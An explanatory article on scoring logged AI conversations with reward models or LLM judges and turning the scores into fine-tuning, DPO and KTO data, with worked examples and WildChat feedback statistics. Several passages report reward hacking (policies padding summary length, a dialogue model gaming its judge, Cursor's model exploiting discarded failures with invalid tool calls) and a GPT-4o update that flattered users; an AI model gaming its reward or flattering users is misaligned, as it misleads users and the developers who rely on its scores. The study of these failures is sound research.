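# Model-judged selection of past interactions as training data for AI systems

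## How an AI model can judge past conversations and choose training data

A company that runs an AI system, such as a chat assistant or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, keeps records of what the system wrote and did and how users responded. In model-judged selection, an AI model scores these records, and the company uses the scores to choose which ones to train the next version on. The scoring model may be the one that produced the records or a separate one.

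Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This training alone produces a model that continues a text. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later stage called post-training, and they use scored records at this stage. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, that post-training has long depended mainly on fixed collections of examples and ratings from expert annotators. Conversations with users are among the most abundant data that language models produce, yet according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), developers typically discard them.

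### From a conversation to a training example

Suppose a tenant pastes a clause from her lease into a chat assistant and asks how much notice she must give before she moves out. The assistant writes three paragraphs on tenancy law and gives the answer as thirty days. She replies that the clause requires sixty and she only wanted the number. The assistant answers "Sixty days", and she thanks it and leaves.

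The company's server logs the user's request, the model's response or actions, and whatever the user does next. Lambert shows in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training that developers usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with its content and a role: system (for background instructions), user or assistant. A live service also needs to track which conversation each turn belongs to. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that trains agents while people use them, and it does this tracking with a session identifier in every request. The framework also separates the agent's main replies from side jobs such as organizing its memory, and trains only on the main replies.

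A judge, which is any model whose scores or verdicts decide what goes into training, then scores the record. In the lease conversation, it might give the first response 2 out of 10, because the user immediately had to correct it, and the second response 8.

The third step is to apply a selection rule, which turns scores into training data. A rule with a threshold of 7 would drop the first response and keep the second. Another rule might build a preference pair, which is two responses to the same request with one marked as better. For the tenant's original question, "Sixty days" would be the better response and the three paragraphs the worse one. Jin and colleagues build some of their pairs similarly. They prompt the model to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply using the user's follow-up, then pair the rewrite with the original, but they discard the rewrite if a judge scores it lower. Other rules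 include best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses.

Finally, the company trains the policy, which is the model that learns from the data the judge selected. Training adjusts the policy's weights so that responses like the kept one become more probable after requests like the tenant's. Lambert explains that developers usually mask the user's messages during training so that the policy learns to respond to requests rather than to write them. A single lease question barely changes the policy, but many thousands of records chosen by the same judge can change how it usually responds.

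These steps can run at the same time. In Wang and colleagues' framework, the policy answers the next user while the judge scores earlier replies and a third program updates the weights.

Several training methods can make use of the selected data:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to reproduce the chosen responses token by token.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons of responses, trains a model to predict their choices, and then adjusts the policy towards responses that this model scores highly.
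- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes the preference labels from an AI model instead of from people, an idea that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to Anthropic's Constitutional AI.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

### Reward models and LLM judges

One kind of judge is the reward model, a model trained to give a response a number that predicts how much people would prefer it. Developers commonly build one by taking a language model and adding a small output layer that produces a single score once the model has read the whole response. They train it on preference pairs. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It starts from the assumption that each item has a positive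 strength, and that the probability of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as *e* raised to a score *s*, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives "Sixty days" a score of 2.1 and the three paragraphs a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1 / 1.33 is about 0.75. The model predicts that people would choose the short answer about three times out of four. A difference of 2.2 would raise the figure to 90%, and equal scores would give 50%.

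Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the weights to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the chosen response. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the annotator picked the short answer and 1.39 if she picked the long one, so a less probable choice carries a larger penalty.

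Predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both scores would not change any prediction. Comparisons between two responses to the same request therefore determine the gap between their scores, but not how a score of 2.1 on a lease question compares with a score of 2.1 on a poem. Using a single threshold for all requests assumes that scores are comparable across requests, which the training data did not establish.

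DPO uses the same formula but replaces the reward model's score with one computed from the policy's own probabilities. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, multiplied by a constant. Training raises the better response's score relative to the worse one's.

The other kind of judge is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted, without special training, to grade or compare responses in words or numbers. Lambert reproduces a typical prompt, which instructs the model to compare two assistants' answers to a user's question impartially, explain its assessment, and then print a fixed code for "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judges, which give a single conversation an absolute score (from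 0 to 10 in that study), from pairwise judges, which pick the more successful of two conversations. Selecting conversations by a score threshold requires pointwise scores, but preference pairs can come from either method.

According to Lambert, LLM judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models, but they cost less to set up, and developers use them widely. An LLM judge gets its standards from its prompt and its own earlier training, while a reward model learns them from the people behind its training data, who need not be paid annotators. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model directly on users' reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They extracted 186,000 instances of feedback and taught the model to predict how satisfied the user was, without using preference pairs. It matched or beat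 conventional reward models in their tests.

### Where the material comes from and what the judge scores

Conversations with real users are the most obvious material. WildChat, a dataset used often in this research, holds more than a million of them. They are especially valuable because what users do after getting an answer often shows whether it helped them. Researchers call these signs implicit feedback, as distinct from explicit ratings.

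An agent's records of its own work are a second source, and they may contain no human reaction. When an agent edits a code repository, the record contains its changes and the test results. When it works in a terminal, the record contains the printed output and the exit code, which shows whether a command succeeded. Wang and colleagues treat all of these as the "next state" after an action, just as they treat a user's reply. A passing test counts as a sign of success and an error message as a sign of failure. Hundreds of cloud environments running in parallel also produce many more sessions than one person's assistant does.

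Developers can also sample responses only for training. The policy writes many candidate responses to a request, and a judge picks among them. Users never see the candidates, so only the judge evaluates them. Jin and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each request, scored them all with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more responses per request as the usual number when developers only want to fine-tune on the best ones.

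Sampling has the technical advantage of producing on-policy data, meaning candidates that come from the version of the policy now in training. Logs are usually off-policy because they come from an older version or another model.

Many experiments mix data from different sources. Jin and colleagues wanted to train a Llama model without copying ChatGPT's style, so they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new assistant replies to fit them. The users' requests and follow-ups are real, but the follow-ups were written in response to ChatGPT's original replies, so they are weaker evidence about Llama's new ones.

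The same experiment assessed different parts of a record in different ways. Before any training, a filter removed low-quality *requests*, such as those from which the policy would learn little. The reward model scored *responses*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each user's *reaction* as a new request, another attempt with feedback, another attempt without feedback, or praise. Only reactions classified as another attempt with feedback led to rewrites.

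A score for one part of a conversation is weak evidence of the quality of the others. A clear, useful request can receive a bad response, and a good response can get no reply. Developers still often treat the reaction as a score for the response before it. Wang and colleagues show their judge each action and the state that followed, and the judge votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward for the action. If the user asks the same thing again, the action gets a −1. If the reaction also contains a correction ("you should have checked the file first"), the judge condenses it into a hint about what the policy should change, information that the score alone doesn't provide.

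### Why developers want it

The first reason to use a model is that there are too many conversations for people to read. By mid-2025 users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At thirty seconds a message, about 2.6 million people would each have to work an eight-hour shift to read one day's messages. Use has grown since then, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* refers to more than a billion people.

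Labels from an AI model are also cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Human comparisons "scale with labeling budgets", as Jin and colleagues note, while logs grow with use at no extra cost.

Developers also want training requests to resemble the ones their model will receive. Annotators answer questions set for them, outside any task of their own. Jin and colleagues tested one aspect of this, variety, by measuring the average difference in meaning among 500 requests from each of several datasets, with higher scores indicating more variety. Their WildChat data scored 0.865, slightly above the more varied of two widely used annotated datasets, which scored 0.848 and 0.751. A varied dataset could still miss what people commonly ask. Logged requests almost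 by definition cover common questions better, at least for the people who already use the product.

### The gap between the score and the need

The next model learns what the judge rewards, which may differ from what users need. OpenAI met this problem in one of the early uses of RLHF on language models. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and trained policies to get high scores from it. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) outperformed one with 12 billion that had learned only from human-written examples.

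But OpenAI's own account, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the human judges tended to prefer longer summaries and that the policies drifted to the maximum length allowed. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% once the researchers controlled for length, so length explained some of the gain but not most of it.

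The team then trained policies with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the starting model, and asked people to rate the results. Past a certain point, the summaries got worse. When a 28-year-old man asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, an over-trained policy summarized his post in a garbled line beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model had seen a limited range of summaries, and its scores became unreliable outside that range.

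LLM judges are open to the same failure. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training models to predict what a person would say next in a conversation, with an LLM judge supplying the reward. The judge's scores rose throughout training, and after 1,000 steps they were about 1.8 for models that reasoned in writing before answering and 1.4 for models that did not. But the trained models assigned far lower probability than before to what the people had really said. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Written reasoning made the hacking faster. The researchers could detect it only because they had the real human replies for comparison, and most logged conversations have no such reference.

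User reactions alone do not show whether an answer is correct. If the tenant had not reread her lease, she would have thanked the assistant for "thirty days", and a judge that scores reactions would have kept the false answer. A judge would have caught the error if it had compared the answer with the lease clause. Training can even strengthen a model's habit of pleasing users, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people.

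A single score also loses information even when the judge predicts preferences accurately. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course points out that people's preferences drift while they label, depend on how the question is framed, and cover several qualities at once. A reward model reduces them to one number. Training uses only that number, so a response that scores well for being accurate is as likely to be selected as one that gets the same score for sounding friendly.

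## Rules for turning a judge's scores into training data

Different selection rules can turn the same scores into very different training sets. The scores below are invented, out of 10, and are for responses to three requests from a chat log. Users saw only the logged responses. The policy wrote responses A, B and C later, and a separate safety check flagged one of them as dangerous advice.

| Request | Logged | New A | New B | New C |
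|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much notice must I give under this lease? | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Why does this spreadsheet formula return an error? | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Can I take a sleeping tablet after two glasses of wine? | 3 | 5 | 6 (flagged) | 4 |

### Keeping the best responses

The simplest rule is a threshold. A threshold of 7 keeps four responses for fine-tuning: A for the lease, and the logged response, A and B for the spreadsheet. It keeps none about sleeping tablets, so the next model gets no training on the question that the current one answers worst. A developer who had only the logged responses would keep just the spreadsheet one, which scored 9.

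Rejection sampling instead selects the highest-scoring of N new responses to each request, and the developer fine-tunes on those. With N = 3, this keeps A for the lease, B for the spreadsheet and B for the sleeping tablet. All three requests stay in the training set, but the sleeping tablet request now contributes the dangerous answer, because none of its responses scored higher than 6.

Lambert contrasts this with taking the top K responses from the whole table. The top three overall are the spreadsheet's 9 and 8 and the lease's 8, so the sleeping tablet is again left out. He warns that this version can favor easy requests. Filters that check for correct answers have the same bias, according to *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025). If a policy solves one math problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, ten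 attempts at each will yield about nine correct answers to the first and, more often than not, none to the second.

*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), repeats rejection sampling in rounds. In each round, the policy writes K responses to each of about 2,000 requests, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the top-ranked response to each request. The improved policy then writes the next batch. Because the method uses only the ranking within each request, scores don't have to be comparable across requests, such as a question about a lease and a request for a poem.

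The RAFT paper tested its method on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The starting model's responses averaged 0.77 on the reward model's scale. Training on the best of 8 responses to each request raised the average to 2.18, the best of 16 to 2.25, and the best of 32 to 2.33, so quadrupling the samples added only 0.15. This fits the paper's bound, under which the expected gain from taking the best of K responses grows no faster than the square root of log K. Because the same reward model chose the data and measured the result, these figures mainly show that the trained model learned to produce responses the reward model scores highly. Human comparisons on 100 requests are better evidence of quality. People preferred RAFT's responses by 66 to 14 over those of one model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 44 to 32 over those of another. The rest were ties.

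*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google, 2023) introduced ReST, which selects training data with a rising score threshold. In the "Grow" step, the policy generates many responses to each request, in this case translations of a sentence, and a reward model scores them. In the "Improve" step, the policy trains on the responses that score above the threshold. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so the team ran several Improve steps on the same batch, raising the threshold from 0.7 to as much as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each successive step used fewer, higher-scoring responses, and a lower learning rate to avoid overfitting.

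On German-to-English translation, the average score (now out of 100) rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 with a second Grow step. Human raters also scored every version of ReST above ordinary supervised training, but they rated one Grow step best, while the reward model's scores kept rising with more. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from its original outputs.

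### How far best-of-N moves the policy

The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the responses that the new policy gives and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is than under the old policy. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. For best-of-N, the standard bound is

KL(best-of-N, original policy) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula is derived using *u*, the share of the policy's possible responses that a given response outscores. For a random response, *u* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density N·u^(N−1), so the top responses become N times as likely and the bottom ones are almost never selected. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives log N from the factor N and −(N − 1)/N from the factor u^(N−1).

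The bound is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. It grows slowly because each doubling of N eventually adds only log 2, or about 0.69.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the judge prefers 1. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the actual divergence never exceeds log 2, the value it would have if the model always output 1. The formula is close to exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice, as is usually true of long answers.

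They also proved that a best-of-N response beats an ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 98% for N = 64. The judge's scores decide which response wins, so a 98% win rate is compatible with no improvement for users. The bound on divergence limits the size of the change but not its direction. Best-of-3 changes the policy very little, but in the table the change is towards bad medical advice.

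The effect of selection compounds over repeated rounds. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected distribution perfectly, two rounds of best-of-8 would equal one round of best-of-64, and endless rounds would leave only the responses that the judge scores highest.

### Pairs for DPO

A developer can also use the low scores. The common rule for DPO pairs the highest-scoring response to each request with the lowest-scoring one. Across all four columns of the table, the pairs are A over the logged response for the lease (8 against 2), the logged response over C for the spreadsheet (9 against 4), and the flagged B over the logged response for the sleeping tablet (6 against 3). Standard DPO does not use the size of these gaps, so all three pairs count equally.

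Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair as

L = −log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the request, y_w the better response and y_l the worse one. π is the probability under the policy, π_ref the probability under the frozen copy of the starting model, β a constant, and σ the logistic function. The loss shrinks as training raises the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one.

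Before training, both ratios are 1, the difference is 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63. It would also fall to 0.63 if the better response became half as probable and the worse one an eighth as probable, because the loss depends only on the difference. A falling DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that good responses are becoming more common.

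The loss gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, and the weight shrinks once the order is right. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that DPO does not directly raise the probability of an excellent response that is missing from the pairs. No choice of rejected response can make up for a weak chosen one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that the conventional way of building pairs can fail. It compares 21 sets of pairs and recommends a rejected response that scores about two standard deviations below the average for that request. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 64 samples is on average about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 500 about 3, so the worst sample falls further below the recommended score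 as the number of samples grows.

A very bad response may teach little. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) similarly argues that in math and reasoning, wrong answers with coherent reasoning and the expected format make better negative examples than arbitrary errors. In the lease case, a short, confident "thirty days" would teach more than gibberish.

### Single labels for KTO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) suits logs, which usually contain one response per request, because it needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed it in *KTO* from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With a threshold of 7, the table gives four examples labelled good and eight labelled bad, including all four answers about the sleeping tablet.

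Let r be the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the frozen copy, and let z be an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall. The loss is

- for a good response: λ_good × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))
- for a bad response: λ_bad × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

The loss falls as good responses rise above the reference point z and bad ones drop below it. The two λ weights correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, so each good response in the table would count two to three times as much as a bad one. They also suggest giving more weight to extreme scores, which would give the lease's 2 and 6 different weights.

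KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the main judge of quality. On Llama-7B, KTO still beat DPO with 90% of the good examples removed. Most of this data came from split-up preference pairs, which are cleaner than a company's logs. In another test that kept only one response per request, as in a log, KTO beat DPO with 72% less data.

KTO also gives almost no weight to examples that are very hard for the policy to fit. This limits the harm from wrong labels, which are common in real feedback, but the policy also learns little from difficult examples that are correct.

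### Weights and vetoes

Weighting keeps every response and uses the score to set how much each one counts. If the weight equals the score, the spreadsheet's 9 has four and a half times the influence of the lease's 2. Responses scoring below 7 account for 35 of the 67 points across all twelve responses, so more than half of the training weight would go to responses that the threshold rule discards. Developers can shift more of the weight to high scores, for example by squaring the scores, and a threshold is the extreme case in which every weight is 0 or 1. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) derives its filter as a simplified form of weighting each sample by its chance of earning a high reward. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) applies weights to whole conversations.

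A veto removes a flagged answer whatever its score. Here it removes the answer about the sleeping tablet, so best-of-N keeps A, which scored 5, and the DPO pair becomes A (preferred) and the logged response (rejected). Vetoes work only on harms that the checker can recognize, and in experiments with repeated training, some policies moved towards harms that the checker missed.

### What an imperfect judge lets through

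Under all of these rules, the judge's mistakes carry over into the training data, and how much damage they do depends on the log. For example, suppose a judge that is right 80% of the time, on good and bad responses alike, scores two logs of 1,000 responses each.

| | Log that is 60% good | Log that is 10% good |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses kept | 480 | 80 |
| Bad responses kept | 80 | 180 |
| **Share of the kept set that is good** | **86%** | **31%** |
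| Good responses rejected | 120 | 20 |
| Bad responses rejected | 320 | 720 |
| **Share of the rejected set that is good** | **27%** | **3%** |

The judge improves both logs, but most of what it keeps from the second is bad. That log has nine bad responses for every good one, so a judge that wrongly accepts 20% of the bad ones keeps more bad responses than the log has good ones.

The judge keeps 80% of the good responses and 20% of the bad, so filtering multiplies the odds that a response is good by 4. The odds rise from 3:2 to 6:1 in the first log and from 1:9 to 4:9 in the second. For 86% of the responses kept from the second log to be good, the judge would have to be about 98% accurate. A filter is therefore least reliable on the tasks that the policy usually fails, which are the ones where developers most want improvement.

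Raising the threshold can help if it removes a larger share of the bad responses than of the good ones. If a stricter setting keeps 30% of the good responses and only 2% of the bad, the second log yields 30 good and 18 bad, or 63% good, but the training set is much smaller. A second judge can also help if its errors are independent of the first judge's. One with the same accuracy would raise the share of good responses from 31% to 64%, while a copy of the first judge would make the same mistakes and leave the share at 31%.

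### What a log cannot show

A log records only how the user reacted to the response she got. If the assistant told a tenant "thirty days", the log doesn't show how she would have reacted to "sixty days", or to a question about which clause she meant. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes this problem in systems such as search engines and ad placement. Logs are biased because they over-represent responses that the old system favored, and incomplete because they lack feedback on the alternatives.

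Inverse propensity weighting corrects the bias. Each record counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would give that response than the old one did. Suppose an assistant answered 1,000 lease questions, giving a long answer 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time:

- 900 users got the long answer, and 450 of them were satisfied.
- 100 users got the short answer, and 80 of them were satisfied.

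Overall satisfaction was 53%. The developer wants to know what it would be under a policy that gives the short answer 90% of the time. Each short record gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each long one a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The weighted number of satisfied users is 80 × 9 + 450 × 1/9 = 770 out of 1,000, so the estimate is 77%. This is correct if the two satisfaction rates stay the same under the new policy, since 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%.

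But the estimate now depends almost entirely on 100 records. If the old policy had given the short answer only 1% of the time, there would be ten such records with a weight of 90 each, and a different reaction from one user would move the estimate by nine percentage points. If it had never given the short answer, weighting could not recover the missing reactions. Swaminathan and Joachims describe a common remedy, capping the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 5, the estimate in the first example would be 45% instead of 77%.

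The noise is much worse with language models, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If a new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more probable than the old one did, the weight for the whole answer is more than 17,000.

The correction also needs the old policy's probabilities. A company can store them when it serves a response, but many logs lack them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trains on logged interactions and acknowledges that an exact correction would require ratios its logs do not contain.

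*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on a log's successes has a clear goal even when the old data are left uncorrected, which is to imitate the old policy as it behaved when it succeeded. The first training step also points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to its reward. Old data need correcting only if the developer wants every later step to be the right one for the updated policy.

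Still, a model that imitates the log can learn only what the log contains. Dong and colleagues sample new responses for this reason, since a fixed dataset would have to cover everything the best policy might do, and there are far too many possible responses for that. Fresh samples also need no correction for an older policy. But no user has reacted to them, so the judge's estimate has to replace the user's reaction, and the filter arithmetic above applies to that estimate.

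### Discarding a bad example and training against it

Threshold filters and best-of-N discard low-scoring responses, while DPO and KTO train against them. A discarded response becomes less probable only to the extent that training on the kept responses takes probability away from it. Training against a response directly lowers its probability, but the lost probability can shift to any other response, including a worse one.

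*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why negative rewards are risky with old data. If plain REINFORCE is applied to a log with a reward of +1 for every good response and −1 for every bad one, the positive half of the objective is highest when the policy reproduces the good responses in the proportions found in the log. The negative half can keep improving indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Cutting a bad response's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective by 4.6 times the response's share of the log, and cutting it by another factor of 100 improves it by the same amount again. A policy that trains on its own fresh samples soon stops producing the bad response, which ends the penalty. When the policy trains on a log, the response stays in the data, so the penalty continues and the policy's outputs can eventually break down.

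Stopping early or penalizing distance from the old policy prevents the breakdown, but according to the same paper, both work by ignoring some or all of the negative examples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also recommends limiting the size of each update, because plain REINFORCE can converge to an inferior policy when the data are poorly distributed. In DPO and KTO, the gradient from an example shrinks automatically as the policy moves away from that example.

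Wrong labels are another reason for caution. In the log that was 60% good, 27% of the rejected responses were good. Discarding the rejected responses loses some useful data, while penalizing them trains the policy away from good answers. In the log that was 10% good, however, 97% of the rejected responses were bad, so their labels are far more reliable than those of the kept set.

The evidence on whether negative examples improve training is mixed. Jin and colleagues got better results from preference training than from fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. But Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that RAFT, which trains only on successes, was competitive with PPO and with GRPO, a method that scores each response relative to others for the same request. They also proposed a variant that uses negative examples but skips requests whose sampled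 responses are all correct or all incorrect, and it made training more stable.

Discarding failures can also backfire, because the policy is then never penalized for them. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found its model exploiting this by making invalid tool calls. In the sleeping tablet example, a threshold of 7 means either dropping the question or penalizing all four answers, and neither gives the policy a good answer to learn from. A good answer has to come from more samples, a stronger model, or a rewrite that uses the user's correction.

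## What recorded conversations reveal about user satisfaction

Training on users' corrections works only if users give them and a model can recognize them. Researchers have studied both conditions mainly in WildChat, because companies seldom release their logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), for example, studies how people's use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changes over time, but it repeats the analysis on WildChat because the Copilot data could not be published.

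### WildChat and its users

The WildChat team put a free chatbot running GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demos. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree to the release of their conversations. The original dataset holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Ai2, which publishes the dataset, warns that the site mostly attracted developers and other people connected to IT, and that anonymity may have skewed the conversations towards toxic content.

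Some of the traffic was not ordinary conversation. *WildVis* (2024), which introduced a tool for browsing the data, found a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Jin and colleagues removed these, along with users with more than 100 conversations, whom they associated with automated requests. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and has huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only conversations from before September 2024. Peng and colleagues filtered the same release heavily by language, length and content, but they list no cut-off date.

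WildChat identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses. Even after cleaning, the later release has about 1.4 conversations per address, so it rarely shows whether a user who was pleased with an answer at first was disappointed by it days later.

Most conversations contain no user reaction to the AI's response. In a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, 63% had only one user message (Potts and Sudhof, 2026, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*). Any percentage of messages that contain feedback therefore describes the minority of conversations in which the user wrote again.

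### Two classifications of user messages

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. It labeled 27.07% as opening requests, 40.40% as new requests, 26.51% as re-attempts with feedback, 4.77% as re-attempts without feedback and 1.25% as praise. Peng and colleagues classified only follow-ups, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a sample of 10,000.

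A user making an opening request has no earlier response to react to, so a fair comparison excludes these requests. Re-attempts with feedback and praise then make up 27.76 of the remaining 72.93 percentage points, or 38%.

| | Jin and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | The opening request and the later message | The previous message, the reply and the latest message |
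| What counted as feedback | Another attempt at the same task, including a revised request | Strong and explicit evidence only |
| Negative feedback, or re-attempt with feedback | 36% of follow-ups | 17% |
| Praise | 2% | 1% |
| **All feedback** | **38%** | **18%** |

Both studies found that praise is rare. They differ almost entirely in how much negative feedback they found, and their definitions probably explain much of that difference. One WildChat user asked what wearing a hood signified in an imagined world, and then how the world's social classes saw the practice. Jin and colleagues give the second question as an example of a re-attempt with feedback. Peng and colleagues' prompt treats a follow-up question without clear cues as neutral, so the same message would almost certainly have counted as neutral in their study.

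GPT-4o also compared each message with the conversation's opening request. If someone keeps refining one essay, every later message is still about that request and can look like a re-attempt. This may be why re-attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn.

A spot check by Peng and colleagues supports this explanation. They read 200 classified follow-ups and found that about 14% of the neutral ones, or about 11% of all follow-ups, were questions related to the previous response. Counting these as feedback would close more than half of the gap. The two teams also used different filters, models and releases of WildChat, and neither ran both prompts on the same messages, so the exact effect of the definitions is unknown.

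A developer's choice of wording could therefore double the number of users who appear dissatisfied. The broad definition produces more training data, but some of it penalizes responses that had no faults. The strict definition misses users who hint at a problem without naming it.

The prompt's wording can also lead the judge to record its own opinion as the user's. Peng and colleagues used a second prompt, with five levels of satisfaction, to build the training set for their reward model. If a user's message was unclear, this prompt allowed gpt-oss-120b to check the response and record a good one as "positive engagement" and a poor one as a rejection. The team also relabelled about 12,310 neutral examples as positive because a similar message nearby was positive. They had checked 20 such cases and found that 90% supported this assumption.

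### Counts by human readers

Figures from human readers vary even more. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) examined the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from a site where people try out and compare chatbots. Removing non-English and offensive conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. Across the 101 cases of feedback in these conversations, users repeated or rephrased a request in 37, asked for clarification in 24, corrected the model in 18, said it was wrong without explaining why in 13, and gave positive feedback in 9.

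In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same five categories but labelled every follow-up in 34 WildChat conversations. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. These conversations averaged about six user messages, far more than usual for WildChat, and the sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole dataset.

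People who labelled the same messages agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 in the 2024 study and 0.70 in the 2025 one. Models matched the human labels less well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the open model Mixtral search their conversations. It found 58 of the 101 real cases (57%), but it flagged 134 cases in total, so only 43% of those it flagged were correct. In Liu and colleagues' fully labelled conversations, 61% of what GPT-4o-mini flagged was feedback, but it found only 36% of all the feedback.

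Mixtral then extracted 173,859 examples from all of LMSYS-Chat-1M. If its precision was the same there, a human reader would count about 75,000 of them as feedback, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider many of the mismatches debatable. Both models are old, and newer ones probably do better. Peng and colleagues spot-checked gpt-oss-120b's positive and negative labels and judged them highly accurate.

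### Silence and unnoticed errors

Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret, because a user who leaves without comment may be either satisfied or dissatisfied. Jin and colleagues say praise is rare because users often leave once they are satisfied. Potts and Sudhof, however, treat an abrupt, unexplained ending as a sign of failure. They call it "the walkaway", and it was the most common of their eight types of failure.

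Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 100,000 conversations and labeled 63% as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. A developer who looked only for complaints would miss most of the failures.

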